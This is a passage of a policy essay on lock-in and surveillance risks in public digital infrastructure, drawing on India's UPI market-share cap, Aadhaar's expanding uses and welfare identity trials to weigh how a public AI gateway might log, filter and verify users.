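*Growing Retail Digital Payments* (Copestake, Kirti and Martinez Peria, 2025), an International Monetary Fund study, used data on all UPI transactions to examine whether interoperability let people switch apps. In August 2017, a year after the national launch, 45 per cent of payers used the same app. A rival that entered the following month served only customers at first, and they paid shops that still used other apps. In a closed loop, it would have had to win over customers and shops at the same time. It began to win shops in 2019 and had a substantial share of them by 2023. Two of the apps that arrived after August 2017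 each later handled at least a fifth of the value that payers sent.

People also moved towards more reliable apps. When an app's failure rate was one percentage point lower in one quarter, the value of payments it handled was about 4 per cent higher in the next. *India's Frictionless Payments* (2025), by the same economists, concludes that "switching is easy, and users are not locked in". NPCI supplied the data, but newcomers probably could not have grown so large beside an app with that head start if customers had needed the same app as the shops they paid.

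Switching apps is easy partly because a customer's money stays in her bank account, and she leaves nothing valuable behind. She can also change banks and keep the same app.

Yet Copestake and colleagues found that the three largest apps handled more than 95 per cent of payments, counted by the payer's app. The payer and the payee used the same app in half of all payments, whereas random pairing with market shares like those of 2024 would give somewhat below 40 per cent. Some of the difference may not come from lock-in, since the two largest apps are strong in different regions and people mostly pay others nearby. But some companies had also given shops QR codes that only their own app could read, until RBI banned such codes in 2020. The apps also sell loans and insurance, and customers who use those have more to lose by leaving.

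### The 30 per cent cap

NPCI tried to limit this concentration. In its *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2020), it barred any outside company's app from starting more than 30 per cent of UPI payments over a rolling three months. New apps had to comply from January 2021, while apps already above the limit had until the end of 2022.

Under its *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021), NPCI warns an app when its share reaches 25 per cent and again when it passes 27. Above 30 per cent, the app must stop accepting new users, though existing users can still pay through it. NPCI can grant an exemption, normally for up to six months, during which the app may accept up to half of those who apply. NPCI also drafted a message for people the app turns away, with the words "you'll have to wait a while".

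No large app has had to send that message. In a December 2022 circular, NPCI moved the deadline to the end of 2024, citing UPI's "present usage and future potential" and "other relevant factors". Finextra's *India delays UPI market share cap deadline* reports that NPCI moved it again two years later, to 31 December 2026, "considering various factors".

A month before that deadline, Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026) reported that NPCI had not yet decided whether to postpone the cap a third time but probably would, though for a shorter period. NPCI was waiting for the return of a merchant fee on UPI transactions, which would give smaller apps some income to spend on finding customers. In October the authorities delayed the fee until after Diwali, according to VCCircle's *India postpones UPI payment fee rollout until after Diwali*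 (2026), and it was still not in place by the end of November.

PhonePe had 45.1 per cent of payments in October 2026 and Google Pay had 31.9 per cent. Their combined share fell from 85.1 per cent to 77 per cent in two years, so the market has become less concentrated even though the 30 per cent cap has not been enforced. The threat of enforcement may have helped, but nobody can tell from the shares alone. At the pace of those two years, Google Pay would drop below the cap in about eight months, while PhonePe would take more than eleven years.

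Enforcing the 30 per cent cap would not reduce PhonePe's share quickly. If all users make payments equally often, its share would fall to the cap only after the number of UPI users had grown by half and every new user had joined another app.

PhonePe's co-founder Rahul Chari told Business Standard that the risk of relying on a few apps was "a solved engineering problem", because users can substitute one app for another. He has an obvious interest in saying so. At UPI's volumes in mid-2026, a day-long failure at PhonePe would disrupt more than 300 million payments, and many of those customers would not have a second app ready. But if he is right, his argument supports enforcing the cap as much as dropping it. The cap would then do users very little harm, since anyone PhonePe turned away could install a different app in a few minutes.

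Although UPI's open protocol left people free to switch, most still use one of two companies. The protocol also didn't make the operator's cap easy to enforce. NPCI ended person-to-person collect requests in nine weeks, but six years after announcing the cap, it has yet to enforce it against the two companies it was mainly aimed at. The software is unlikely to be the obstacle, because refusing new sign-ups is about as simple as refusing a type of message. The cap is harder to enforce because it would hurt the two firms that bring UPI most of its traffic, along with anyone who wanted to sign up with them, whereas few companies depended on collect requests between individuals.

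### Safety rules that go out of date

AI models have weaker network effects than payment systems, so a public gateway would retain users mainly through switching costs. A start-up may have tuned its prompts to one model, written its software for one interface and waited months for approval to use a sensitive capability. The subsidy also makes leaving more expensive, since a firm that objected to a logging rule on the IndiaAI portal would have to pay market rates elsewhere.

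Lock-in matters more because AI safety rules become outdated quickly. Anthropic has already loosened Fable 5's biology filters, and a Chinese model reportedly caught up with Mythos Preview's cyber skills in about five months.

A rule that withholds a capability because nobody else offers it loses its purpose once a rival catches up. If that happens five months after the rule is set, an operator that reviews its rules every six months will enforce it for one month too long. An operator that reviews them every two years, the length of each extension NPCI gave the largest payment apps, will enforce it for nineteen months too long. During that time, honest users go without the capability while attackers use the rival model. Infrequent reviews also delay new restrictions. If people discover a new way to misuse a model the week after a review, the rules won't cover it until the next one.

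A rule is harder to change when other companies have to write software to comply with it. A gateway can alter a daily quota or replace a filter on its own servers overnight, without any change to the apps that use it. But if every request must carry an identifier for the app's customer, thousands of companies have to write software that supplies it. If the identifier later turns out to be useless, or a danger to privacy, those companies will already have paid for that work, and some will have built other features that depend on it. A cautious designer would therefore put as little as possible into the shared format, and keep thresholds and lists of forbidden uses in a separate policy file.

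iSPIRT makes a similar claim for DEPA, which it calls "evolvable" and "modular". The history gives this some support. iSPIRT and its partners added clean rooms and electronic contracts without changing the Account Aggregator system, which still works as before. But adding a part is easier than removing one that people depend on, and DEPA has not yet had to do the harder thing.

### Dependence on chip makers and other suppliers

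The clean rooms could tie a government to its suppliers, because attestation relies on keys that trace back to the chip's manufacturer. Even if a government writes its own software and builds its own data centre, it can't issue those keys for another company's chips. iSPIRT lists Intel, AMD and ARM as possible sources for the main processors, but only NVIDIA for GPUs.

The parts also have to work together. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* requires the operator of a GPU clean room to use a protected mode on the main processor as well as NVIDIA's own attestation procedure, and to record the exact hardware for each deployment. The security claim covers that combination, so an operator who changes processors has to validate the system again. Intel describes a software workaround that connects its protected environments to NVIDIA's chips but reduces speed, as an interim step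 toward a faster hardware method. Buyers can choose between processor makers, but can't assume that all their processors are equally ready to work with NVIDIA's chips.

If half of a country's GPU clean rooms used AMD processors and half used Intel, a flaw found in one maker's attestation would force the key service to stop releasing keys to half the rooms until the maker repaired it. A flaw in NVIDIA's part would stop all the rooms. The government could fall back on ordinary servers, contracts and audits, which protect data less well but would keep a hospital's model running.

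India's design has another single point of control. Samyog, the not-for-profit that runs the key service, also approves the code that may run in the clean rooms. According to iSPIRT, the key service runs on protected hardware, so even its administrators can't read the keys. This keeps the keys secret but doesn't guarantee that the service will stay available. If Samyog closed, or took a year to approve an update, its users would have no alternative under the present arrangement.

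The private alternative may be worse. According to iSPIRT, cloud companies are signing custom deals worth $200 million to run models in their own clean rooms, which lock the data inside one vendor's system. An open standard lets several firms host the rooms. But *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study for the Asian Development Bank, found that openness can still leave a country dependent if it lacks computing power, people who can test the model locally and an organisation to maintain it.

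Ownership of ordinary software can also cause trouble. Digi Yatra, which uses facial recognition to let passengers through Indian airports, handles the personal data of over 100 million people. *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home* (Rajkotwala and Jadhav, 2026) reports that the foundation that runs Digi Yatra and the company that built it are in the Delhi High Court, disputing which of them owns the rights to the underlying software. A ministry that commissions an AI gateway could avoid this kind of dispute by signing a clear contract on ownership before anybody depends on the system.

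### The cost of complying

Safety rules can also entrench the largest companies. Suppose logging, testing and checking customers cost every AI firm ₹5 million a year. That is a quarter of revenue for a start-up earning ₹20 million, but 0.025 per cent for a company earning ₹20 billion. The large company can easily afford to comply and may even welcome the rule.

iSPIRT accepts that safety can become "another barrier to entry" and argues that shared infrastructure is the answer. If the state builds the safeguards once, small developers don't each have to build their own. In the example, a gateway might keep the logs and run the filters for ₹200,000 a year. The start-up would still have to check its own customers, because the gateway can't see them. If that cost ₹2 million, its total burden would drop from 25 per cent of revenue to 11, which is a large saving, though the big company still has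 it much easier.

UPI supports part of iSPIRT's argument. Its shared back end made payment apps cheaper to build, and more than 200 joined. Staying in business was harder, because the apps could not charge for payments and the largest ones had other products to sell. Cheap safeguards may similarly bring more AI start-ups to a public gateway but do little to help them survive there.

### Versions and expiry dates

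The simplest way to replace an outdated rule is to number the versions of a standard and accept both the old and new ones for a few months, so that apps can update at their own pace. The overlap is harmless if the new version only rearranges some fields. If the new version contains a better filter, people who want to misuse the model will keep choosing the old version until the operator retires it. An operator would do better to apply a new filter to every version on the same day and save long overlaps for format changes.

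A rule with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it, so somebody has to decide whether to keep it. Ordinary review can be weak, as the UPI cap shows. In 2021 NPCI promised to review its procedure at least every six months, which would have meant about eleven reviews by now. Yet it has postponed the deadline two years at a time, with a sentence or two of explanation and no published test for when the cap would finally apply.

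Stinckwich and colleagues propose a firmer approach for AI. They studied what it would take for an AI system to count as a digital public good, a label for open software, data and models that meet a published standard. They argue that governance must continue throughout a system's life, not end when it receives the label, because people retrain models and put them to new uses. They want funding, procurement and renewal to depend on regular reports of outcomes. Their survey had only 37 respondents, and the scheme hardly has a track record for AI, since the standard's managers had tentatively approved very few AI systems and formally recognised none. But the same principle would suit gateways well. A gateway's operator could be required to publish how many requests a rule blocked, how many of those blocks were mistakes and what the rule cost, or lose the rule.

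Officials forget deadlines, so it matters what happens when a requirement expires. A limit on how many translations an account may request can safely lapse, but a block on help with dangerous pathogens should probably stay in force until somebody decides to lift it, with overdue reviews reported automatically to a regulator or parliament.

### Several operators and portable records

Account Aggregator has several licensed companies doing the same job, so a customer who dislikes one can use another. A government could likewise certify two or three organisations to run AI gateways on a common standard. If one failed or treated its users badly, they could switch to another, and the government would have a replacement ready. Samyog's work could be divided in the same way, with a second organisation able to approve code and release keys.

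Competition between gateways causes problems that it doesn't cause in banking records. Operators would be tempted to attract customers with looser filters, and a user limited to 100 requests a day could get 300 by joining three gateways. To prevent this, the operators would have to share their request counts and lists of suspended accounts. Somebody would have to run that shared register, which would bring back some of the central control the government was trying to avoid.

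Users also need to be able to take their status, data and models with them when they switch gateways. A security tester who has spent a year earning access to stronger tools would have to start over at a new gateway unless the old one gave her a signed record of her status. The record need only state what she was approved for, by whom and until when. It shouldn't include her prompts, which the new operator doesn't need. Start-ups would want their retrained models and logs in a standard format. UPI users can switch apps easily because their money stays in their bank accounts, and a gateway could similarly let customers keep their data and models in storage they control.

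None of this removes the dependence on chip makers. A government can certify clean rooms on at least two makes of processor and rehearse moving a job between them. For GPUs, it can do little except avoid requiring a clean room where an ordinary server would be good enough, as for most translation.

### A definition in law

Someone must have the power to impose these remedies on the operator. Rajkotwala and Jadhav point out that no Indian statute defines digital public infrastructure or attaches any safeguards to it. The term appears in policy papers and in the G20 leaders' 2023 New Delhi declaration, but it has no legal force. Digi Yatra's chief executive has said that the platform wants "DPI status" to expand into hotels, offices and examinations. It isn't clear who could grant that status, or what the platform would have to do in return.

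Some systems called public infrastructure, such as Aadhaar, have their own Act. Others, including UPI and Digi Yatra, belong to not-for-profit companies that operate with the state's endorsement. These companies fall outside the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens demand documents from public authorities. RBI regulates NPCI, but NPCI writes UPI's rules while promoting its own payment app, BHIM, on the same network. In 2016, a committee appointed by the finance ministry recommended separating the infrastructure and regulatory functions. The recommendation was not binding, and according to Rajkotwala and Jadhav, nobody acted on it.

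The data protection law fills only part of the gap. It requires yearly audits and impact assessments from organisations the government has listed as "significant", and serving the whole country doesn't automatically put a system on that list. An AI gateway could therefore open to millions of people before any outsider had checked that it worked as its operator described.

A statute does not guarantee restraint, since Aadhaar has one and still spread to many new uses. It can also create lock-in, because legislatures are slow to amend it. The European Union needed a new regulation to change the dates in its AI Act. If parliament wrote a filter's threshold or a list of forbidden requests into an Act, correcting a mistake could take years. Parliament would do better to legislate on who may change the rules, how much notice users get, what the operator must publish, who owns the code and where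 a person can appeal, and leave the thresholds to a body that can revise them within weeks.

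## Surveillance and wrongful exclusion

Whoever runs a public AI gateway holds its logs, and critics worry that the state would use them to watch people. They argue that safety logs tie requests to the people who made them, and that requests to an AI model reveal more than payments do. They also argue that once an organisation stores such data, somebody finds a new use for it, and that the laws that should prevent this are either weak or later changed by parliament. If all four claims hold, a government that builds logging for safety also builds a surveillance system, even if it didn't intend to.

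The identity checks behind the logs can also turn away people who are entitled to a service. Economists have measured this in two large randomised trials in India, with very different results.

### What a log reveals about a person

The first step is true of almost any log that would help an investigator, since the police must be able to trace a forged letter to the forger. It is less true of a meter that only counts usage, or of a gateway that records start-ups' accounts but not their customers.

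Replacing names with numbers doesn't reliably prevent people from being identified. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Within days the *New York Times* had found one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in her town and for people who shared her surname.

Her case also supports the second step. A payment record might show a ₹500 payment to a clinic, while someone asking a chatbot a question might describe her symptoms, her fears and what she hasn't told her husband. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is over a million people a week.

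Most requests are much less sensitive. A 2025 study by OpenAI and academic economists found that about 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. A full bank history can also be very revealing. But a few sensitive entries are enough to make a log dangerous to the person who wrote them, and the operator can't tell in advance which entries will be sensitive. The second step fails completely for rented GPUs, because the IndiaAI portal does not receive what its users type.

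### New uses for old data

Function creep is the use of a system or its data beyond its original purpose. This has already happened once with chat logs. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that its users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright suit by the *New York Times* and others. The order lasted until late September. That November, the judge ordered the company to give the plaintiffs' lawyers 20 million chats with the identifying details removed. A court supervised all of this, and the lawyers received the chats under a confidentiality order, but users who had deleted their chats could hardly have expected them to be kept for a lawsuit.

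Singapore's ministers had said that data from TraceTogether, the government's Covid contact-tracing system, would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government acknowledged that the police could demand the data for criminal investigations and had done so in a murder case. The following month, Parliament limited such access to seven categories of serious crime.

Aadhaar is a longer test, because India's courts and parliament have argued over its limits for years. In September 2018, the Supreme Court of India upheld most of the Aadhaar Act by four votes to one. The majority relied heavily on the system's design. When a ration shop or bank asks the Aadhaar authority to check a fingerprint, the authority learns which organisation and device sent the request. It doesn't learn the location, internet address or purpose of the check, and the Act forbids it to collect the purpose.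 The majority called the system "purpose blind" and concluded that it did not tend to create a surveillance state.

But they cut back several of its rules, and parliament and the government later revised some of those. PRS Legislative Research's *The Aadhaar and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2019* is the source for the 2019 changes in the table.

| Matter | The court in 2018 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
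| The authority's records of each check | Six months at most, with no five-year archive | The 2021 regulations kept six months |
| Checks by private companies | No right to them on the strength of a contract | Voluntary use by banks and telecoms firms from 2019, and a route for other companies from 2025 |
| Bank accounts and mobile numbers | No compulsory link to Aadhaar | Aadhaar became one of several accepted proofs of identity |
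| Disclosure for national security | A more senior official should decide, together with a judge | A more senior official decides, without a judge |
| Disclosure by court order | The person concerned must get a hearing | Only a High Court or above can give the order |

The court's decision stopped phone companies from insisting on Aadhaar and ended the five-year archive. Parliament also made one rule stricter than the court had asked by moving disclosure orders from district courts to High Courts. But it left out the judge whom the majority had wanted in national-security cases, which get the least outside scrutiny.

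Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, dissenting, saw Aadhaar as a bridge between separate stores of data, according to the summary in People's Archive of Rural India's *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and another versus Union of India and others*. The authority may not know why a fingerprint was checked, but the hospital, bank or ration shop that requested the check does. If they all file their records under one number, anyone who obtains two sets can join them. Regulations also require organisations that request checks to keep their own logs for two years and then archive them, so the six-month limit applies only to the authority's copy.

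Supervision of those organisations has been indirect. According to *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*, a report by the state auditor (CAG), the authority engaged Deloitte in 2018 to assess each organisation's security every year. Deloitte was to give its report to the organisation it had assessed, and to tell the authority each month which organisations it had audited.

The argument that persuaded the majority in the Aadhaar case would not apply to a public AI gateway. The Aadhaar authority can verify someone's identity without knowing why the check is needed, but a gateway that stores prompts would have a record of what each request is for. If people logged in with Aadhaar, their Aadhaar numbers could also be used to link that record to other databases, which was the risk Chandrachud described.

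### Aadhaar's spread up to 2026

On 31 January 2025 the government opened a route for private companies to use Aadhaar checks. Press Information Bureau's *Aadhaar Authentication expanded to government and private entities for providing various services* (2025) mentions e-commerce, travel, tourism, hospitality and health. The permitted purposes, as quoted in Biometric Update's *UIDAI expands Aadhaar authentication to private sector for public interest services*, include "promoting ease of living of residents", which almost any consumer business could probably claim to do. Companies still need the central government's approval, according to Mondaq's *Aadhaar authentication for private entities*.

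The state also expanded its own uses of Aadhaar. Since 1 October 2026, households have needed a biometric check to get subsidised cooking gas refills. Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*, questions how voluntary the system remains. Also in October, Macdonald (2026), in *UIDAI plans Aadhaar reforms for Indians abroad as it broadens domestic use*, reported plans to extend Aadhaar to Indians overseas. Of these uses, the closest to what Chandrachud feared came in November, when Delhi's government authorised Aadhaar checks for a platform that brings citizens' data together (Hindustan Times, *Delhi govt notifies Aadhaar authentication for Unified Data Platform*, 2026).

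Business Today's *UIDAI launches new face authentication software development kit to ease Aadhaar access* (2026) reports that the authority handles about 100 million checks a day and is preparing for 250 to 300 million. At the current rate, six months of checks produce about 18 billion records. The court limited how long the authority could keep each record, but the number of stored records can still triple as people use the system for more things.

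Defenders can fairly reply that the government published each of these changes and had a legal basis for them, and that many people like not having to carry papers. The changes show that the system acquired new uses, but not that officials have used the authority's records to track anyone, which would be a much more serious kind of function creep. Some recent changes also reduce what the authority learns. In November the Marathi newspaper Pudhari News described "offline" checks for hotels, hospitals and gig workers. A hotel, for example, verifies a digital signature on the guest's details without contacting the central database, so the authority gets no record of the stay.

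An AI gateway's designers should probably expect the same pattern. Once the gateway's login has verified a security researcher, few people would object to her also using it to apply for GPU time. After ten such additions, people might be using the same login for everything.

### The state's exemptions from consent

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act does little to restrict the state's use of personal data. It lets public bodies process this data without consent to provide subsidies, benefits, licences and similar services, subject to some conditions. It also exempts criminal investigators from most of its duties. The central government can exempt an agency from the whole Act by naming it in a notification, on grounds that include state security and public order.

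The Act requires a private company to erase personal data once it has served its purpose, unless another law requires the company to keep it. One of the Act's exemptions frees the state from this duty. A ministry that ran an AI gateway could therefore keep old logs that a start-up would have to delete, unless some other rule required the ministry to delete them.

The government can also demand information from companies for purposes such as national security, and the rules of November 2025 let it forbid those companies from telling the person concerned. A privately run gateway would therefore protect people from the state less than it seems to.

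The constitution still applies to an exempt agency. Since the Supreme Court recognised a right to privacy in 2017, any state intrusion on that right has had to be lawful, serve a legitimate aim and be proportionate. *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law* (Chakravarty, 2026) discusses the state's exemptions in light of these requirements. But a court can judge proportionality only if somebody brings a case, and people rarely sue over a search if they don't know it happened.

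### Registration and filtering in China

China's government already requires AI companies to combine identity checks, logs and filters, and it uses them partly to suppress political speech. Rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require services to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card, before letting them publish. China's cybersecurity law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months, whereas India's Aadhaar authority may keep its records for no more than six months.

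Rules on generative AI followed in August 2023. They require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered. If a user does something illegal with a model, the company must restrict or suspend the service, keep the records and report the user.

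A Chinese technical standard of February 2024 required each company to write at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Western companies publish the same two measures, detection and wrongful refusal rates, for biology and hacking. The Chinese list of forbidden content starts with political offences, but it also includes ordinary safety matters such as discrimination and breaches of privacy.

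China censored the internet long before it had chatbots, so its AI rules did not make the state authoritarian. India also has courts that strike down regulations. But the Chinese case shows that the same technical controls work equally well for safety and censorship. An operator who wants to block criticism of a minister can change the list of forbidden requests without building a new logging or identity system. Because the list is in a policy file designed for easy updates, the operator can easily hide the change unless required to publish the list or show it to an independent body.

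### The break-in at American telephone companies

People who trust their own government may still have reason to worry about access built for it. A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to be able to intercept a customer's calls when a court orders it. In the autumn of 2024, officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several of those companies. The FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information subject to American law enforcement requests under court orders. In December a White House official said the hackers had broken into at least nine companies.

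A foreign intelligence service could have learned from the copied material whom the United States was watching. A safety log creates the same risk, because a list of accounts that an operator has flagged for virology or hacking requests is useful to anyone trying to recruit or warn those people.

An earlier case in Greece shows the danger more clearly. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders tapped about 100 phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's, by secretly switching on interception functions that the manufacturer had built into the exchanges for police use. Without those functions, the intruders would have had to write their own.

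The American evidence is less clear-cut. Phone companies keep call records for billing, so the hackers could have stolen them even without an interception law. Companies that sell AI models also keep logs for their own reasons, so a state gateway wouldn't be the only target, but it would put many organisations' requests in one place.

### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

Some of the best evidence that identity checks have benefits comes from Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India. Its government introduced biometric smartcards, separate from Aadhaar, to pay wages under a rural employment scheme and to pay pensions. Instead of queuing at a post office, a worker could go to a bank's agent in the village, who checked the worker's fingerprint against the card and handed over the cash.

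*Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) reports an experiment covering 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. The economists persuaded the government to introduce the cards in a random order. The 112 subdistricts in the treatment group got the cards first, and the 45 in the control group waited. After about two years, when roughly half of the payments in the treatment group used the new system, the economists compared everyone in the two groups, including people who never received a card, so any harm to those people would have shown up in the averages.

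Workers spent about 22 minutes less collecting each payment, a fifth less than before, and were paid roughly six to ten days sooner. Their earnings from the scheme rose by 24 per cent without any increase in government spending, because leakage, the money lost between the treasury and the worker, fell by about 41 per cent. In the pension scheme, leakage fell by almost half. The number of people who could get work did not fall. According to Muralidharan and colleagues, beneficiaries "overwhelmingly preferred" the new system, and the workers' time savings alone were worth as much as the programme cost.

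### Food rations in Jharkhand

The same economists found a much worse result in Jharkhand, a poorer eastern state, where households buy subsidised grain from licensed shops. The government began to require an Aadhaar check for each purchase. A household member whose Aadhaar number was linked to the ration card had to give a fingerprint on the shop's machine.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) describes this trial, which covered 132 subdistricts with about 15 million beneficiaries. Of these subdistricts, 87 were randomly assigned to the treatment group and 45 to the control group. The check by itself did not measurably reduce leakage, but it raised households' cost of collecting rations, in time and travel, by about 17 per cent. About 23 per cent of households had not linked an Aadhaar number when the trial began, and the value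 of the food they received fell by 10 per cent.

That loss averages 2.3 per cent across all households, which is easy to overlook. But it fell on people who depend on cheap grain and whose only mistake was not completing a form.

In mid-2017 the state started using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each shop, and sent less to shops that should still have had stock. Leakage then fell sharply, but households also received much less, because shopkeepers who had already sold the missing grain had too little to hand out. The state did not randomise this change, so the evidence for its effects is weaker. The economists estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the whole period of reform.

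The state had also been cancelling ration cards that it said belonged to "ghosts", or people who didn't exist. The Wire reports that the research network J-PAL surveyed a sample of the cancelled cards and found that close to 88 per cent belonged to genuine households.

### Why the results differ

The fallback seems to have mattered a great deal. In Andhra Pradesh, people without a card could still get paid the old way, but an unlinked household in Jharkhand depended on the shopkeeper's goodwill or an exception procedure.

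The theft also took different forms in the two states. In Andhra Pradesh, officials could claim wages in workers' names or take a share of the cash, and the cards made both harder, partly by moving payment to a new agent. In Jharkhand, a ration dealer could take a real customer's fingerprint and then give her four kilos instead of five. Confirming her identity did not prevent this, because the theft did not depend on a false one. Nobody can say how much each of these differences contributed, because the two states differ in many other ways, including wealth and the quality of administration.

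The Supreme Court considered exclusion in 2018, before the results of the Jharkhand trial were available. The majority relied on the authority's claim that its biometrics were 99.76 per cent accurate, and declined to scrap the system over a failure rate it put at 0.232 per cent. At today's volume, that rate would mean 232,000 failed checks a day, though many people succeed on a second try. The rate also leaves out the households that lost most in Jharkhand, because people with no linked number never reach the scanner. During the hearings, the authority told the court that only about 88 per cent of checks for government services succeeded.

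The court did order that nobody entitled to a benefit should lose it because a check failed. The government was still working on this eight years later, in October 2026, when the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported new rules from the social justice ministry that let people use other documents if they have no Aadhaar number or their biometrics fail. Ration shops are also getting face recognition, according to Business Standard's *UIDAI announces 5 initiatives to make Aadhaar services more accessible* (2026). Face recognition should help labourers with worn fingertips, but not families with no linked Aadhaar number.

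A public AI gateway needs a fallback for the same reason. It could give people without a verified identity a small daily quota for translation and other low-risk tasks, and ask for proof of identity only when they want more. Its designers should also find out which misuse an identity check would stop. If the forgers mostly use their own verified accounts or stolen ones, the check would repeat Jharkhand's first phase, which hurt honest people without stopping the theft. Someone rejected by both the login and an overcautious filter may give up and not appear in any statistic.

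### Shorter and thinner logs

Deleting records early is the simplest protection, but it prevents more investigations the longer people take to complain. Suppose a gateway receives a million requests a day, and half of all complaints about misuse arrive within 30 days, 80 per cent within 90 days and 95 per cent within 180 days.

| Records kept for | Requests in store | Investigations that start in time |
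|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 million | 50% |
| 90 days | 90 million | 80% |
| 180 days | 180 million | 95% |

Extending retention from 90 to 180 days doubles the amount of stored data at risk but saves 15 per cent of the investigations. An operator could measure its own delays and choose the period accordingly. It could also keep flagged requests longer than the rest, provided the filter doesn't flag too many legitimate ones.

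A log without content protects people better than one kept only briefly, because nobody can steal prompts that the operator never stored or force the operator to hand them over. Filters can still read each request as it passes, but the operator can't search earlier requests for a method of misuse that researchers discover later. Nor can it connect the steps of a task that someone split over several weeks.

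### Credentials that do not name the holder

A gateway often needs to check that a user is entitled to something but doesn't need to identify her. David Chaum invented a method for this, the blind signature, in the early 1980s. An issuer checks the user's identity and signs a token without seeing the token itself. She later shows the signed token to the gateway, which can verify the signature but can't trace the token to her, even with the issuer's help.

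In the version based on RSA, a widely used signature system, the issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. Raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, gives the original number back. The user picks a token m and a random number r, and sends the issuer m × rᵉ. The issuer raises this to the power d, which gives mᵈ × r. The user divides by r to get mᵈ, the issuer's signature on m.

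With toy numbers, let n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. The user's token is 5 and her random number is 2. She sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. The issuer computes 7⁷, which leaves 28, and returns it. She halves that to get 14. The gateway checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, which matches her token. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the gateway sees only 5 and 14. (Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and scramble the token first.)

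Apple's devices have used a scheme of this type since 2022 to assure websites that a visitor is probably a person. For an AI gateway, the issuer could give each verified adult 100 tokens a day, and the gateway would reject any token that had already been used. This would enforce a quota and stop one person from holding twenty accounts, without creating a record of who asked what.

Misuse becomes much harder to detect because the gateway can no longer link requests from the same person. It therefore cannot count alarms per account or suspend a user after repeated blocked requests. A compromise is to give each person a pseudonym that changes every day. The gateway could then link ten harmful requests made in one afternoon, but not ten spread over ten days.

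The protection also has limits. A prompt may contain the user's name, and an internet address may reveal her location. If only twelve people in the country hold a credential for virology, using it narrows the user to those twelve. The protection also depends on the issuer. In July 2025 China introduced an optional national internet identity that lets people register for services without giving each company their name, but the police ministry helps run the system and can still connect the identity to the person.

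### Splitting the key

An operator can encrypt full records and divide the key so that no single organisation can read them. The standard method, secret sharing, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7. The designer picks a line with a random slope, such as 7 + 5x, and gives out its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 as shares, which are 12, 17 and 22. A court could hold the first share, a privacy regulator the second and the operator the third. Any two of them can work out the line and find the key, which is its height at x = 0. With the arithmetic that real systems use, one share alone reveals nothing about the key.

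This arrangement would have forced intruders like those in the American telephone networks to break into two organisations before they could read the records, although it would not have protected data in use elsewhere. It is also a technical equivalent of the judge whom the Supreme Court wanted in national-security cases. Parliament could leave the judge out of the law with a few words, but removing a court from a split key means rebuilding the system, which more people would notice.

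This mostly slows investigators down. If it takes two days to bring the shares together, the police can still trace a forger, but nobody can use the records to stop an attack in progress. In practice, the operator would also have to give up searching all users' histories for suspicious patterns, because that would require unlocking every history. The split gives little protection if all the holders answer to the same minister.

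### Letting people see who looked

Estonia's data tracker, a page on the government's portal, uses records from the X-Road data exchange to show people which public bodies have looked up their data. Someone who finds an unexplained lookup can ask the body for the reason and complain to the data protection inspectorate.

The tool covers only databases that have installed it, and it helps only people who check it. More seriously, it would tip off suspects. A forger who saw that the police had opened his gateway records would probably destroy his copy of the model that night. Police therefore need to be able to delay the entry, but a delay that officials could renew indefinitely would hide the searches people most want to know about. A fixed maximum that only a judge could extend would hinder investigators little. Routine lookups by officials outside an investigation can be disclosed immediately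 without hindering investigators at all.

### The United Nations safeguards

The United Nations has published a broader set of recommendations, the Universal DPI Safeguards Framework. The first version, from September 2024, lists 13 risks, 18 principles and about 300 recommended processes and practices, according to the Universal DPI Safeguards Hub. The recommendations cover a system from the first idea to maintenance and assign tasks to governments, regulators and others. One is to compare a proposed system with other policies before building it. Another is for civil society groups to bring strategic lawsuits when a system fails vulnerable people.

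Both would have been useful in Jharkhand, where a comparison might have led the state to weigh the grain before scanning customers. But the framework is voluntary, and ministries face no penalty for ignoring it. Taneja, Stabilito and Illavarasan (2026) report in *How the DPG Standard and the Universal DPI Safeguards Framework* that the framework was updated in 2025 and that a new programme gives countries training and technical help. Their examples of good practice include MOSIP, an open-source identity platform used in more than ten countries, whose own developers described its compliance. The three writers work for organisations that promote the framework and related standards.

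The framework doesn't weaken detection until a government applies it. Its principles of collecting little data and deleting it on time then make detection harder, because logs contain less and are kept for less time. Its demand for transparency would hinder detection less and is mostly unmet at present. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, from May 2026, complains that the public can't see how governments' AI systems store and process people's data, whether officials built the systems or bought them. A gateway's operator could answer that complaint without helping forgers by publishing what it logs, how long it keeps each field, and how many times each agency asked for records.
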